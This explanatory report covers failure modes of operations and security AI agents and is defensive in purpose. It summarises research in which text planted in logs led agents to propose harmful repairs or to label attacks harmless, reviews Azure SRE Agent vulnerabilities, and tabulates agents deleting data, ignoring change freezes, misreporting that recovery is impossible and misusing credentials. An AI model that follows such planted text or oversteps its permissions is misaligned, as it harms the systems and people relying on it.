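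A team can prepare for Hochstein's incident with fairly little effort by limiting the agent to one or two repairs per incident before software pages a person, and by giving the engineer on call a single switch that removes write access from every agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud engineering system with a similar limit, in which each run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a fixed number of retries.

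### Why the silence proves little

The shortage of public failures is weak evidence that these agents rarely fail, because most failures would leave little trace. When a read-only agent names the wrong cause of an outage, customers see only a longer outage, and the company's post-mortem will probably describe the original fault rather than the agent's mistake. When an agent wrongly closes a security alert, the mistake may go unnoticed until the intruder does something conspicuous. When an agent wrongly locks out a user, the user calls the help desk, where the case can look like a forgotten password.

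Companies also decide how to classify the incidents they find. Amazon attributes the Kiro disruption to misconfigured access, so a company that classified its incidents the same way would record no AI failures. The public learned about the disruption only because employees talked to a newspaper.

Public incident databases mostly repeat press reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kiro includes articles based on the Financial Times report, along with Amazon's reply. The OECD has an entry on the Meta case that it labels as AI-generated (OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026)). The entry refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw is not a Meta product, and the press accounts describe an internal Meta system. A researcher who used such entries to count incidents by product could easily attribute an incident to the wrong product.

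Many failures may also have gone unreported. Microsoft says its agents mitigated 35,000 incidents. If they had first made things worse in 1% of those, there would be 350 such cases, and outsiders would probably have heard of none of them. The SANS survey of security professionals suggests that many problems are never published as case histories.

A company should at least keep its own count of repairs that somebody had to reverse, accounts that staff unlocked soon after an agent blocked them, closed cases that analysts reopened, and diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. Logging each stage of a diagnosis is much more useful than recording only that the final answer was wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work that split root-cause analysis into four logged stages, which let engineers find the stage that had failed and rerun the investigation from there with a correction.

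### Hostile text in logs and tickets

An operations agent spends most of its time reading text, some of which comes from strangers. If someone types a sentence into an online shop's search box and the search fails, the error log may record the whole sentence. Prompt injection happens when an agent treats such text as an instruction. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an accurate log can still contain an attacker's words, because logs are meant to record exactly what visitors send.

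Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* how an outsider could exploit this without an account or any knowledge of the system. The attacker sends requests that cause errors and contain a plausible but false explanation for them. The requests also suggest a "repair" that weakens the system, such as returning to an older program version with a known security flaw. The errors can also trigger an alert, so the attacker can start the agent's run as well as supply its evidence.

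The researchers ran 180 trials on three test applications, with two kinds of agent and two OpenAI models. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of trials on average. The attack succeeded less often with the newer model, GPT-4.1, than with GPT-4o, but still worked 84% of the time. Both models are now old, and the attack needs testing on current ones before anyone applies these rates to a product.

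When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with standard prompt injections, which tell the model to abandon its task, none worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts. The successful attack instead offered the agent a quick way to finish its task, and products designed to detect prompt injection often missed it.

A trial counted as a success for the attacker once the agent submitted the harmful repair, even though a person could still have rejected it. But the agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the exact version of the program in use. An engineer who checked such a detail would find it correct and might trust the rest.

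The same team built a defence that removes text written by users from logs and other records before the agent reads them. It blocked the attacks in their tests and did not harm the agents' normal work. The defence relies on engineers rarely needing a visitor's exact words to find a fault. When they do need them, such as when an unusual character in a customer's name makes checkout crash, a person would have to read the original record.

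Security agents can't use this defence as easily, because the attacker's text is often the evidence they need. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested the effect of leaving that text in, using a small model, GPT-4o mini, and artificial security logs, with 120 attacks in each test. With no defence in place, false claims of authority in the logs led the model to label 68% of the attacks harmless. Summaries were even easier to manipulate. In 96% of cases, text imitating the log's structure led the model to omit the attack, play it down or call it harmless.

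Simple defences reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes methods that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would avoid. Under the defence with the lowest average, the best method still succeeded against 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. As in the operations study, direct orders to ignore earlier instructions did little or nothing, so a team that tests its agent only with such orders will overestimate its security. Pandey and Bhujang used one model that could not search for more evidence, so current agents may do better or worse.

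Tickets, runbooks and chat records carry the same risk, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds that they may be stale or incomplete even when no attacker is involved. An agent cannot easily tell an outdated runbook from a sabotaged one, and in both cases it needs to check the instructions against the live system before relying on them.

AWS documents four protections for DevOps Agent: limits on what it can change, limits on which accounts it can reach, classifiers meant to detect prompt injection, and a journal of each step, which the agent can't edit afterwards. AWS warns that custom tools weaken these protections, as do malicious insiders who can write to the logs or labels the agent reads.

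The limit on changes is the most dependable of the four because it works even when the model is misled. It doesn't stop a false repair from appearing in a mitigation plan that an engineer then carries out, and it can't fully cover the newer staged repairs. The journal helps establish what happened, but only afterwards.

AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data. This is nearly impossible for a public website, since anyone who requests a page can add a line to the log. The shop could instead identify the log fields that outsiders can fill and remove them before the agent reads the log. It could also allow software only from approved sources, so that no diagnosis can lead to installing an attacker's program. To test these changes, an engineer can submit a harmless false explanation through a public form in a test environment and see whether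 the agent repeats it.

### Flaws in Azure SRE Agent

An agent service can also expose customers' data even when the model makes no mistake. On 2 April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the part of Azure SRE Agent that sends live sessions to users' screens (MITRE, *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). According to the security company SecurityV0 (2026), the service checked that a user had a valid Microsoft account but not that the account belonged to the right customer, so anyone with a free account could watch another company's agent at work.

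An eavesdropper could read the users' questions, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave AI, who demonstrated the flaw, saw deployment credentials for live web applications in a test agent's output. The password in Suri's Redis repair shows how such credentials can end up in an agent's output.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical and knew of no exploitation. The lack of known exploitation is limited reassurance, because watching a session changes nothing in the customer's systems and would leave few signs there. The repair also can't protect a password that somebody has already seen, so customers who used the agent before April should work out which credentials its sessions displayed and replace them.

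SecurityV0 counts the whole public preview as a period of exposure, which would mean the exposure lasted more than ten months. Microsoft reserved the flaw's identification number on 10 March, the day the agent became generally available. Organisations sometimes reserve these numbers in advance, so the date doesn't prove that Microsoft knew about the flaw at launch.

Microsoft disclosed a second flaw on 6 August. A missing authorisation check let someone with limited access gain more, and the flaw is rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity (Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026)). The first flaw let outsiders read data, while this one is also rated as able to seriously damage data and the availability of systems. According to the published scoring, an official fix exists and no working attack code was known. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the same short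 description, which is too brief for customers to judge whether anyone could have misused their agents.

Customers can't inspect or repair the maker's servers, but they can limit the damage by keeping the agent's role narrow, using credentials that expire quickly and deleting agents that nobody uses.

### Signs and controls

Teams can spot some of these failures early enough to act, but they have to prevent the others because those show few visible signs. The last three rows cover failures in which an agent does no harm itself but leaves an incident unattended.

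| Failure | Visible sign | Preventive control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a credential meant for another task | Activity under an identity it does not normally use | Tokens that allow one task only, and none in files or logs the agent reads |
| The agent inherits an engineer's permissions | Its changes appear under the engineer's name | A separate identity, and a second person's approval for production changes |
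| The agent deletes production data | Missing records or a burst of delete requests | Separate databases, delayed deletion and backups stored elsewhere |
| The agent ignores a freeze | Changes during the freeze | Removing write access until the freeze ends |
| The agent wrongly reports that recovery is impossible | No restore attempt in its log | A restore procedure that staff have practised |
| A person follows the agent's wrong advice | A sudden increase in who can see data | A second person's approval for changes to access rights |
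| The agent keeps repairing the wrong cause | Several changes and no improvement for customers | A limit on attempts, then a page, and one switch to stop all agents |
| The agent stores a bad lesson | The same mistake in unrelated investigations | A person's review before a lesson takes effect |
| The agent closes a real attack as harmless | Often none | Staged attacks, and stronger evidence for closing than for escalating |
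| The agent locks out a legitimate user | Staff unlock the account soon afterwards | Short, reversible blocks, and approval for important accounts |
| Hostile text steers the diagnosis | The diagnosis repeats wording from a field outsiders can fill | Removing that text, approved software sources and no write access |
| The agent service has a security flaw | Often only the maker's notice | A narrow role, short-lived credentials and deleting unused agents |
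| An alert never reaches the agent | An alert with no investigation | A daily comparison of alerts with investigations |
| The budget runs out | The agent stops answering | A higher cap, and alerts that still page a person |
| Nobody answers an approval request | A pending request while customers are still affected | Requests that expire and page the next person |
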